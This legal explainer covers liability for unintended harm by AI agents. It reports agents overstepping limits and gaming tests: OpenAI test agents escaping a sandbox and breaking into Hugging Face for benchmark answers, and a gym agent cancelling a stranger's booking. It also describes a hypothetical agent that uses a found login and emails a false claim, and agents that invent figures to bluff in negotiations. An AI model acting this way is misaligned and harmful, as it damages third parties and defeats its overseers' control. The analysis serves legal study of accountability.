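# Who is legally responsible when an AI agent causes harm that nobody intended

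## What happens when an AI agent causes harm that nobody intended?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a payment account or a program that runs code, so that it can take actions. A person gives it a task in ordinary words, and it works through the steps without a human choosing each one. Businesses and private users now rely on agents to buy goods, manage email, change files and use other companies' websites. While carrying out a task, an agent sometimes injures a third party by taking a step that nobody ordered or knew about until afterwards. Liability law determines whether the injured party or someone else bears the loss.

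Much of that law developed around human wrongdoers. A court ordinarily looks for the person who did the harmful act and then considers what that person wanted, knew or should have known. With an AI agent, software performs the act, but the state of mind is that of the people around it, who were thinking of something else or nothing in particular.

### How an AI agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. The Indian broadcaster NDTV describes an AI agent as a chatbot's ability to answer questions combined with tools that reach the internet, email and credit cards. Software connects the model to these tools in a loop. It gives the model a goal, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a short structured request to do something such as search a catalogue or place an order. The software runs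 the call, adds the result to the text and feeds everything back to the model, which uses the result to produce the next call. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer, the software reaches a limit on steps or spending, or a person interrupts.

The user therefore sets the goal but specifies few of the steps. Anything the agent finds along the way, including a password in a document, becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next step. People can restrict those steps with written instructions or technical limits. An instruction not to use other people's accounts makes the model less likely to do so, but it still may. A payment card that declines purchases above $15,000 blocks them whatever the model outputs, unless the limit itself is flawed.

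Several parties shape what comes out of the loop:

- The developer trains the model. Training affects which requests the model tends to refuse and how long it keeps trying after a failure.
- The vendor builds a product on the model and sells it. It writes the standing instructions, selects the tools and decides which steps need a human's approval.
- The deployer puts the agent to work, and connects it to real accounts, files and money.
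- The user words the task and sees whatever the agent reports back.

One company or person can fill several of these roles, and there may be other roles. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud provider that hosts the model, and notes that openly available models make it even harder to say who should pay. A business can build an agent on such a model without dealing with its developer.

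### The legal vocabulary

In a criminal case, the state prosecutes the defendant to seek punishment and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the claimant, usually the injured party, only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The claimant seeks money (damages) or a court order requiring the defendant to do or stop doing something (an injunction). Governments can bring civil claims too.

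Most civil claims over AI agents will fall under contract or tort. Contract law enforces duties that the parties agreed to. Tort law covers duties that people owe one another without any agreement, such as taking reasonable care not to damage a stranger's goods. Many of these claims are likely to be in tort, because the person whom an AI agent harms has often never dealt with the company that trained or sold it. Statutes add further duties. The Australian law firm Mallesons lists consumer protection and privacy law alongside contract and negligence as risks for organizations that use AI agents, and expects those organizations to be liable in many cases for what their agents do.

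Lawyers rank a person's state of mind from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. A warehouse worker who switches off a cold store because they want the meat inside to spoil acts with purpose. A worker who only wants to save electricity, but is practically certain that the meat will spoil, acts with knowledge. One who is aware of a serious risk that it will spoil and goes ahead anyway is reckless. One who doesn't think of the risk, though a reasonable person would have checked, is negligent. In tort, "intent" generally covers purpose and knowledge. Under strict liability, a defendant can owe damages without any fault. According to Axios, a core dispute about AI agents is whether companies should face strict liability or should pay only when they failed to take reasonable precautions.

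An AI agent is not a legal person, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes, so civil liability has to lie with the people or organizations around it. *The five-day gap*, Cameron's analysis for the legal technology trade, describes software as ordinarily the instrument through which a person acts. A burglar, for example, is responsible for a door he breaks with a crowbar. The comparison works well enough when a person chooses how to use the software, but it works less well when the software makes that choice.

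The word "agent" can also mislead. In agency law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. Calling a program an AI agent does not make it a legal agent. This matters because an employer often has to pay for an employee's wrong even when the employer did nothing wrong itself, a rule known as vicarious liability. HSF Kramer considers it untested whether this rule will apply to AI agents.

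### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the leading real case, from July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and the agents' task was to solve its exercises inside an isolated test environment. They got out of that environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to obtain the solutions. They also used accounts on four other services. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were running with reduced refusals and without the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity, because the company wanted to measure their full capability.

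No human directed the intrusion, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, states in its review, *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). OpenAI's later technical report calls the actions an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the tests. OpenAI has an interest in describing them that way, but other evidence supports the description. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that outside researchers found the agents working for days to get cheated test results accepted. Hugging Face, the victim, counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), a Hugging Face employee says the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had issued its destructive cloud commands only in a mode that simulates them.

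Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials its services use. At the time, the company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and informed law enforcement.

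According to OpenAI, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose model was behind it. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the test on July 19, but staff did not connect it to the breach until July 20, when they compared evidence with Hugging Face. OpenAI made the link public on July 21. Until then Hugging Face had suffered a loss but could not identify a defendant. Cameron notes that a victim in this position may have to make decisions about notifying clients, insurers and the police before anyone can identify the intruder.

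In court, OpenAI's intentions are likely to matter less than what it could have known earlier. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, goes much further in a civil suit filed on November 16, 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

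The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the return of money that people and organizations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta's theory does not require that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. A criminal prosecution would be harder, since hacking statutes generally require that a person intended the unauthorized access.

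OpenAI trained the models, set up the agents and gave them their task, so the division of roles was unusually simple. Even so, Cameron counts three organizations that each controlled part of the boundary that failed: OpenAI, the supplier of software used in the test environment, and Hugging Face itself.

### A gym booking in Melbourne

A much smaller, everyday case shows the same pattern. In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who runs an AI document company in Melbourne, asked an AI agent to book him into a pilates class that was often full. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC story, he was using OpenClaw, a popular tool for running AI agents, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent booked him into classes months ahead, which the gym's rules did not allow, and said it had manipulated the system to do so. Bird then wondered whether it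 could move him up the waiting list for an upcoming class. The agent canceled the booking of the person at the top of the list, and Bird moved from fourth place to third. He asked it to undo the cancellation, but it could not. He then had it write a security report to alert the gym.

The evidence is thin because it rests on Bird's own account, and he has since deleted his blog post about the episode and declined a BBC interview. The Australian government's cyber security agency took the press report seriously enough to issue a public note (ASD, 2026). The note said the user had not explicitly approved the cancellation and called it an example of "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves the stated objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user meant.

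If Bird's account is right, a court deciding whether he had been careless would consider two facts. He asked the agent to move him up a waiting list, which left it few honest ways to succeed, because nobody moves up unless someone ahead leaves. He also made that request after the agent had reported getting around the gym's rules once. Neither fact shows that he intended to make a stranger lose a place, and he says he did not. The court would also consider the gym's part, since its booking system apparently let one customer cancel another's reservation.

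### The restaurant's purchasing agent

The stranger in Melbourne lost a place in a queue, which is too small a loss to justify a lawsuit. A hypothetical case with more money at stake shows how many areas of law one agent can involve in a single task. A restaurant deploys a purchasing agent bought from a vendor, which built it on a developer's model. An employee, the user, tells the agent to buy 400 crates from a wholesaler, and four things follow.

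- (a) The agent orders 4,000 crates instead of 400, at $30 each, from the wholesaler's automated shop. The bill comes to $120,000 instead of $12,000.
- (b) To make room for the crates, the agent uses a login it found in a shared file to change the settings of the wholesaler's cold room. A butcher's goods worth $90,000 spoil.
- (c) A café that was waiting for those goods loses $20,000 in sales.
- (d) The agent emails other customers that the butcher is insolvent, which is false.

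Nobody at the restaurant, the vendor or the developer chose any of these acts. The order was a mistake that a tired clerk might make, but the agent used the login as a means to an end, and a manager would probably call that deliberate if a human employee had done it.

Event (a) falls under contract law. The wholesaler will say that the restaurant agreed to buy 4,000 crates, and the restaurant will say that it never agreed to more than 400. Software handled the order on both sides, so nobody at the restaurant had approved the figure, and nobody at the wholesaler relied on it when the wholesaler's software accepted the order.

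The spoiled goods in (b) are property damage, which tort law ordinarily covers. The butcher could allege that the restaurant negligently set up or supervised the agent, or that the vendor or the developer supplied a defective product. There are also torts of deliberate interference with another's property, and the law on unauthorized access to computers is relevant because of the borrowed login. The wholesaler may be a defendant as well as a victim, since the butcher's goods were in its cold room and someone had left a working login in a shared file.

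In (c), the café lost $20,000 in income but suffered no injury or property damage. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and courts are far more reluctant to award tort damages for it than for spoiled meat. The café may have a contract claim against the butcher for failing to deliver, and the butcher would then want to recover that money from someone else.

The email in (d) raises a question of defamation, the tort of harming someone's reputation by making a false statement to others. Suppliers and customers tend to avoid a business they believe cannot pay its debts, so the harm from the email could last longer than the loss from the spoiled stock. American defamation law generally requires that the defendant was at fault in some way regarding the statement's truth, and nobody at the restaurant wrote the email or read it before it was sent.

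## Which legal rules require intent, and what can stand in for it?

An email that no human wrote or read is hard to judge under legal rules that depend on what a person knew or intended. Fraud, for example, requires a person who knew that a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. By contrast, a seller that fails to deliver what it promised has broken its contract, whatever anyone there was thinking. The table lists the rules most likely to matter when an AI agent causes harm, mainly under US law.

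| Claim or offense | Required state of mind |
|---|---|
| Hacking (federal statute) | Intent to access a computer without authorization |
| Fraud | Knowledge that a statement is false, or recklessness about its truth, plus intent that someone rely on it |
| Trespass to goods | Intent to touch or use the goods, even under an honest mistake about who owns them |
| Defamation of a public figure | Knowledge that the statement is false, or reckless disregard for its truth |
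| Defamation of a private person | None in most states, but the defendant must have been careless about the truth |
| Negligence | None, but the conduct must fall below reasonable care |
| Sale of a product with a manufacturing defect | None |
| Breach of contract | None |

Intent has a broader meaning in tort law than in ordinary speech. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit in it, and she fell and broke her hip. Washington's supreme court held that the boy would be liable if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit there, even if he did not want to hurt her.

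The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarize US case law, would limit this wider meaning of intent to defendants who know that they will harm a particular person or someone in a small, localized group. Without that limit, a developer whose model runs millions of tasks would be an intentional wrongdoer, because it can be practically certain that some agent will damage something. Every large railroad and carmaker would be one too, for the same reason. Under the limit, a record of earlier escapes by a company's agents does not show that the company intended to enter Hugging Face's systems, although it may help to prove recklessness.

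### Replacing intent with an objective standard

If liability depends on intention, people might escape it by acting through a program that has none. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two strategies that courts already use for corporations and for people whose thoughts nobody can observe.

One substitute for actual intent is an ascribed intention, where the court treats an actor as having meant something, whatever the actor really had in mind. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other substitute is an objective standard, under which the court compares the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person and ignores what the defendant was thinking. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, Ayres and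 Balkin would instead require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program. Where the law already sets a stricter standard, as it does for someone managing another person's money, that standard would stay, so that nobody could lower their own duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

The presumption is much broader than the rule Ayres and Balkin use to support it. That rule, substantial certainty, depends on what the actor actually knew, while the presumption covers whatever was foreseeable. Spoiled meat is a foreseeable result of changing a cold room's settings, but a clerk who changes them without thinking is careless and does not intend to spoil anything. Courts would be making new law if they adopted the presumption. They would also need a further step to hold a defendant liable, because Ayres and Balkin agree that the program itself is not the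 responsible party.

Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that the reason for having subjective standards does not apply to current AI programs, which have no political liberty and cannot be frightened into silence. Subjective standards depend on what the defendant really knew or wanted, and they let some harmful conduct go unpunished to protect human liberty. A newspaper that had to pay for every careless mistake about a politician, for example, might stop printing true stories too. The Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a prosecution for online threats, when it required proof that the speaker was aware of how others might take his words.

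Liability can make the people who would pay damages overly cautious. A developer facing damages for careless falsehoods might train its model to refuse any question about a named person's misconduct, and readers would lose accurate answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin answer part of this objection by noting that courts don't excuse a speaker who defames someone with actual malice just because an audience wants to hear it. But that point concerns speakers whose malice a claimant has already proved. It doesn't show how much useful speech would disappear if claimants no longer had to prove malice.

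Ayres and Balkin's argument works better for hacking, since a company has little claim to a protected freedom to run agents that might enter other people's computers. Even there, it suits civil damages better than criminal punishment, because an engineer facing prison has the liberty interest they describe, whether the intruder was a program or a person.

### Reading intent from an agent's conduct

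Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has always been a tool for allocating responsibility, not a report on what goes on in a mind. Courts infer it from conduct, attribute it to corporations, which have no minds, and enforce a contract against a seller who says he was only joking. On this view, the useful question is whether treating an AI agent's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of a particular rule. Gervais and Nay treat whether an AI system should have legal rights or duties of its own as a separate question, and they oppose making it a legal person.

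Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as underestimating how far the law already departs from real mental states. The two positions are closer than this criticism suggests, since both would hold humans liable and would sometimes ascribe intent. They differ in what the claimant gains. Ayres and Balkin mostly arrive at a duty of reasonable care. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, a court could treat the conduct as intentional for a specific purpose, and intentional torts bring broader liability, fewer defenses and sometimes punitive damages.

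They support their view with two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the test environment introduced failures: missing software components, file permission errors, port conflicts and a corrupted configuration. They ran 50 trials, randomizing the order and severity of the failures, and recorded how many approaches the agent tried, how often it succeeded, how long it persisted, whether it referred to earlier failures and whether it drifted to a different goal.

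The agent never drifted from its task. When it gave up, it cited the constraints and did not substitute an easier task, and in some of those cases it had already written complete code that the environment would not let it run. It almost never repeated a failed command unchanged. Oddly, it succeeded more often with all four kinds of failure active than in the low-severity trials. Gervais and Nay suggest that small obstacles led it to patch a failing approach, while severe ones forced it to start again, for instance in another programming language.

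In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software license in 100 sessions. The buyer's instructions were to minimize cost, keep flexibility and obtain the source code, and the seller's were to maximize revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. Every session ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds, and the agreements contained terms that nobody had specified. The agents also bluffed by opening with extreme offers and inventing budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

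Gervais and Nay acknowledge that their controlled tests do not represent all AI systems or establish consciousness or moral agency. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the first evaluation of the results with minimal human steering. They present this as another example of autonomy, but it also means that an AI system helped judge how purposeful AI systems are. Nay founded Norm Ai, which sells AI agents for legal and compliance work, so he has a commercial interest in how courts treat them. It is unclear whether the findings serve that interest, because they could justify stricter rules for such companies as easily as more lenient ones.

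Persistence is evidence that conduct was not random. When a burglar tries the door, then the window, then the skylight, a jury can infer that he wanted to get in. That inference helps prove the offense because getting in is itself the wrong. In the first experiment, the agent persisted at a lawful task that a person had given it, which shows that it followed its instructions. The restaurant's agent likewise kept pursuing its purchase. That would help to show that it used the wholesaler's login as a means of making room, but not that it aimed to spoil anyone's meat. An agent can also cause harm with zero goal drift. In the worst real incident so far, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still trying to pass their test.

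The experiments are more relevant to what the humans knew. Someone who has read these results, or watched an agent work, knows that an agent that meets an obstacle may try another route instead of stopping. Gervais and Nay themselves argue from this that deployers can no longer plausibly call such behavior unforeseeable.

They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional:

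- how much it chose its own steps
- whether it persisted toward a goal
- whether its design led people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did
- how risky the setting was and how vulnerable the people in it were

Only the first two factors concern anything like purpose. An agent does not act more deliberately because its workings are obscure or because it operates in a hospital. Those are reasons to make somebody pay, and a court that relied on them would be moving toward strict liability but calling it intent. Gervais and Nay would probably accept part of this, since they say the factors justify attribution for a given purpose and that the same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. For crimes, they reject machine guilt and focus on what humans knew when they deployed the system.

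### How a company comes to have intent

A corporation can act and know things only through others, so US courts treat an employee's intent as the company's own if the employee acted within the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court applied this rule, called imputation, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), when it upheld a railroad's conviction for paying illegal rebates that its employees had arranged. English criminal law has traditionally been narrower, counting only the intent of someone senior enough to be the company's "directing mind", though Parliament extended the rule to senior managers for economic crimes in 2023. Under both rules, a human being must have had the required state of mind.

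The collective-knowledge doctrine loosens that requirement. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank failed to file the required reports. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank as knowing the sum of what its employees knew, so one employee's knowledge of the reporting rule could be combined with another's knowledge of the withdrawals. The appeals court upheld the conviction.

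The doctrine's reach is disputed. The appeals court also relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties, and some commentators read the case as one about deliberate ignorance. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a different federal appeals court set aside a False Claims Act verdict because the jury had been allowed to combine what innocent employees knew. Combining the facts employees know is also easier to defend than combining their intentions, since two employees who each mean well don't produce a bad intention between them.

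Neither imputation nor combining employees' knowledge can show that a company knew something that none of its employees knew. If one OpenAI employee knew that the safety filters were off and another knew that agents had misused the test software, the company might "know" that it was running a dangerous test, but it still would not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face.

The remaining possibility is to treat the AI agents themselves as the source of intent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that one complaint cites findings that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical." If an employee had written this, it would be highly damaging evidence against the employer. To use the agents' words the same way, a court would have to extend imputation from people to software, which raises nearly the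 same question as whether an employer's vicarious liability covers AI agents.

### The hacking statutes

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Practically any computer connected to the internet is protected. When a user tells an agent to break into a competitor's account, the user's intent meets the law's intent requirement, and the agent is just the tool. The July 2026 incident is harder because, by OpenAI's account, nobody at the company wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

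*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at the US firm Ballard Spahr, nevertheless suggests a route to liability through a provision covering a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and as a result recklessly causes damage. It argues that a company may be reckless if it disables safeguards and runs a highly capable model in an environment connected to outside networks. But under that provision, recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove.

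The cases they cite have the same limitation. Both help a claimant when the access was deliberate and the damage was accidental, but at Hugging Face the access itself was accidental. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a self-copying program that spread across university, government and military computers and caused far more disruption than he planned. An appeals court upheld his conviction because the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access, and he had built the program to get into other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), car owners claimed that a remote update had damaged their vehicles' systems, and a court found that they had adequately alleged intent because Porsche had meant to send the update.

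OpenAI did tell its agents to exploit computers, but that instruction covered test machines that it was entitled to attack. A prosecutor who cited the instruction would therefore have no unlawful intent to transfer under tort law's doctrine of transferred intent, by which someone who swings at one person and hits another has still intended a battery.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they must first show a violation of the statute. The statute expressly rules out civil claims for negligent design of software, which would be the most natural claim to bring over a badly contained agent. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases in which someone uses AI to gain illegal access. The order may make prosecution more likely, but only Congress can change what prosecutors have to prove.

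British law leads to a similar result. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the defendant must intend to secure access to a program or data and must know that the access is unauthorized. Section 3 covers unauthorized acts that impair a computer, and recklessness about the impairment is enough. The section defines "doing an act" to include causing one, which could cover using an AI agent. But the defendant must know that the act is unauthorized, and HSF Kramer doubts that the section applies to an operator who did not know that the agent would act against someone else's system. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, takes much the same view of section 1 in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). The firm identifies a possible gap in the legislation and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offense.

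### Recklessness in putting an agent to work

Recklessness is the most promising substitute for intent because it concerns a decision that a human made. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, recklessness requires knowingly taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. When an AI agent causes harm, the test applies to the earlier choice to run the agent with particular powers and safeguards, rather than to the harmful act.

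The evidence against OpenAI on this point is substantial, though much of it is allegation. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued the company on September 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the test software by May 26 and took administrator control of that software on June 26. OpenAI took the compromised installation offline on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards.

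If the people who restarted the tests understood why the software had been compromised, they knew that containment had already failed once. If they mistook the compromise for an ordinary fault, they may have been careless but not reckless. The California Attorney General's complaint covers both possibilities by alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of the earlier escapes, since ignoring a sign suggests recklessness and missing one suggests negligence.

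OpenAI could answer that the risk was justified, because someone has to measure what dangerous models can do before releasing them. A court would then consider whether a safer test would have shown as much. According to Mishcon de Reya, the weak point was a single connection that let the agents download software packages. Installing the packages beforehand might have made that connection unnecessary.

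Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic found that its own models had entered the systems of three organizations after a misconfiguration left test environments connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. If Anthropic's staff believed this, they did not consciously disregard the risk, and any case against the company would rest on negligence.

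A company cannot always avoid liability by staying ignorant of a risk. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts treat a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Gervais and Nay suggest that refusing to stress-test an opaque system could qualify. Poor monitoring alone would not, because someone must first have suspected the truth. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision about safeguards and the reasons for it. These records help show that the company took care, but they also prove that someone was aware of the risk.

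Even strong proof of recklessness helps only where the law allows recklessness in place of intent. Under the US and British hacking offenses, recklessness is not enough for the unauthorized access itself. Gervais and Nay suggest new endangerment offenses, which would punish creating an unjustifiable risk whether or not harm followed, but legislatures would have to enact them.

As of early December 2026, the known legal response to the incident has been civil, and no criminal charge appears to have followed. LASST relies on a California hacking statute that applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer, or causes someone to access it, without permission. It also cites Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, which prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit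 following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's position that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct.

The new section may not be enough for LASST's claim. It removes the defense that the agents acted autonomously, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI knew about the access, and OpenAI can deny that without relying on the defense. LASST must also show that it was itself injured, and it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. It seeks injunctions and legal fees, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

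California's own suit, for public nuisance and unfair competition, largely avoids the problem. It alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about how safe its testing was. Humans approved those statements, so the state can look for fault without asking what any agent intended. The state will still want internal records of what staff knew. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September and alleges that the company sent back mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

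Other officials are pursuing OpenAI on wider grounds. Bot Mutiny reports that Florida's attorney general, who sued the company in June, asked a court on September 28 to block it from developing models without independent oversight. The Federal Trade Commission has confirmed that it is investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible harm to consumers. None of these proceedings has produced a ruling on how to measure intent when an AI agent carries out an intrusion.

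### The false email about the butcher

In event (d) of the restaurant case, the purchasing agent told other customers that the butcher was insolvent. If the butcher is an ordinary private business, in most states it only has to prove that the restaurant was careless about the truth.

The employee asked for crates and never saw the email, so the carelessness must be in how the restaurant set up the agent. A purchasing agent needs to write to suppliers but has little reason to write to other businesses about a third party's finances. The restaurant could have blocked such messages or required a human to approve them. Ayres and Balkin argue that people who use these systems must take reasonable care over what they publish, because models sometimes make things up. Models have improved since 2024, but even a rare made-up claim can ruin a small business, and approving the email would have taken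 a few seconds.

This case is stronger than an early one that the plaintiff lost. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had not believed the claim, and Walters proved neither negligence nor any loss. The restaurant's email carried no such warning, and its readers had good reason to take it seriously because it came from a business that had apparently dealt with the butcher's supplier.

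The butcher should therefore win against the restaurant, unless the restaurant shows that it took sensible precautions. If the restaurant had switched on an approval step that failed, the butcher would have a stronger claim against the vendor. Ayres and Balkin would treat the vendor and the developer like product makers, with duties to test for false and damaging statements, filter them out and warn users.

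In a similar case, *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy, after an employee misread court records. The Supreme Court let the contractor keep its award of presumed and punitive damages without proving actual malice, because the report did not involve a matter of public concern. The butcher would have a good argument that the email didn't involve one either, although state law might still require more than carelessness for punitive damages.

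Now suppose the butcher is a television celebrity. As a public figure, the butcher must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which created this rule, also determines whose knowledge or doubts count. The newspaper's files contained stories that contradicted an advertisement it had printed, but the Court held that the people responsible for publishing the ad had to have that knowledge themselves. That reasoning makes it hard to rely on collective knowledge. Nobody at the restaurant knew the email existed, so the celebrity butcher would probably lose.

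Ayres and Balkin would reach the opposite result by asking whether the restaurant, the vendor and the developer took reasonable care. Actual malice is a constitutional requirement, so a state legislature could adopt their proposal for public figures only if the courts accepted that the rule does not cover statements by an AI agent. The result under Gervais and Nay's factors is unclear. The agent chose to send the email and its readers had reason to rely on it, but a single email does not show that the agent persistently pursued a goal of harming the butcher.

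The celebrity would have a much stronger claim if a manager had read a draft, doubted that it was true and let the agent send it anyway. Reviewing an agent's emails therefore makes a restaurant less likely to defame anyone by accident, but makes it more likely that a public figure can use an employee's state of mind against it. This difference does not arise in English law, where a claimant generally need not prove fault, although a trading business must show that the statement caused or was likely to cause it serious financial loss.

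## Is the business that uses an AI agent liable as an employer would be?

If a human buyer had ruined the butcher's meat while working for the restaurant, the butcher could probably make the restaurant pay without showing that the restaurant itself had done anything wrong. Whether the restaurant is also liable for harm caused by an AI agent depends on agency law, the mostly judge-made rules about people who act for others.

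### How one person comes to answer for another

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the principal and the agent must both agree to the agency relationship. The agent then has a fiduciary duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit and must follow the principal's lawful instructions.

Control separates agency from other arrangements that benefit a business. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* illustrates this with *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which a company had given a website $8,000 in sponsorship. The site's operator published an email accusing a woman of owning looted paintings, and she sued both the operator and the sponsor. A federal appeals court held that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's actions because it had no right to control what the site published.

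The agent's authority determines which deals bind the principal. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act that way. A buyer whose manager asks for 400 crates has actual authority to order 400. An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorized, and that belief is traceable to something the principal did. If a restaurant has let its buyer place huge orders for years, a supplier can usually hold the restaurant to the next one, even if the manager has privately told the buyer to stop.

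An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man ordered old railcars by email and paid with a check for about $116,000 that bounced. The seller sued the company whose domain name appeared in his email address. The court ruled for the company, reasoning that otherwise a night watchman with a work email address could bind a business to the same contracts as its president. The same reasoning would apply to a mailbox that a business sets up for an AI agent, although contracts made through software are also subject to separate rules.

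The main rule for harm to strangers is respondeat superior, which makes employers vicariously liable for torts that their employees commit within the scope of their employment. The Restatement defines an employee as an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the agent does the work. A client who hires an independent contractor, such as a plumber who decides how to fix a pipe, is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness.

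The scope of employment covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. It ends when the employee acts independently and does not mean to serve the employer in any way. A small departure, such as a delivery driver going two streets out of the way for coffee, is called a detour and stays within the scope. A large one, such as the driver spending the afternoon at a racetrack, is called a frolic and falls outside it.

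A principal can also be liable for its own carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. A delivery firm that never checks its drivers' licenses may have to pay for a crash even if the driver had left the job to do something personal. For this kind of claim, the claimant must prove that the firm was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm.

### Why software does not fit the employer rule

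Only a person can be a principal or an agent, and in law "person" includes companies but not software. The Restatement's commentary therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. DeMott, who led the drafting, compares one to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, agency law treats the user as it would if any other tool had failed. This view predates today's AI agents by well over a decade, and the commentary describes it only as the position "at present".

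The butcher would struggle to hold the restaurant liable in the way an employer would be. An employer is liable for an employee's tort, which is usually a breach of a legal duty. Software has no legal duties, so it commits no tort for which the restaurant could be liable.

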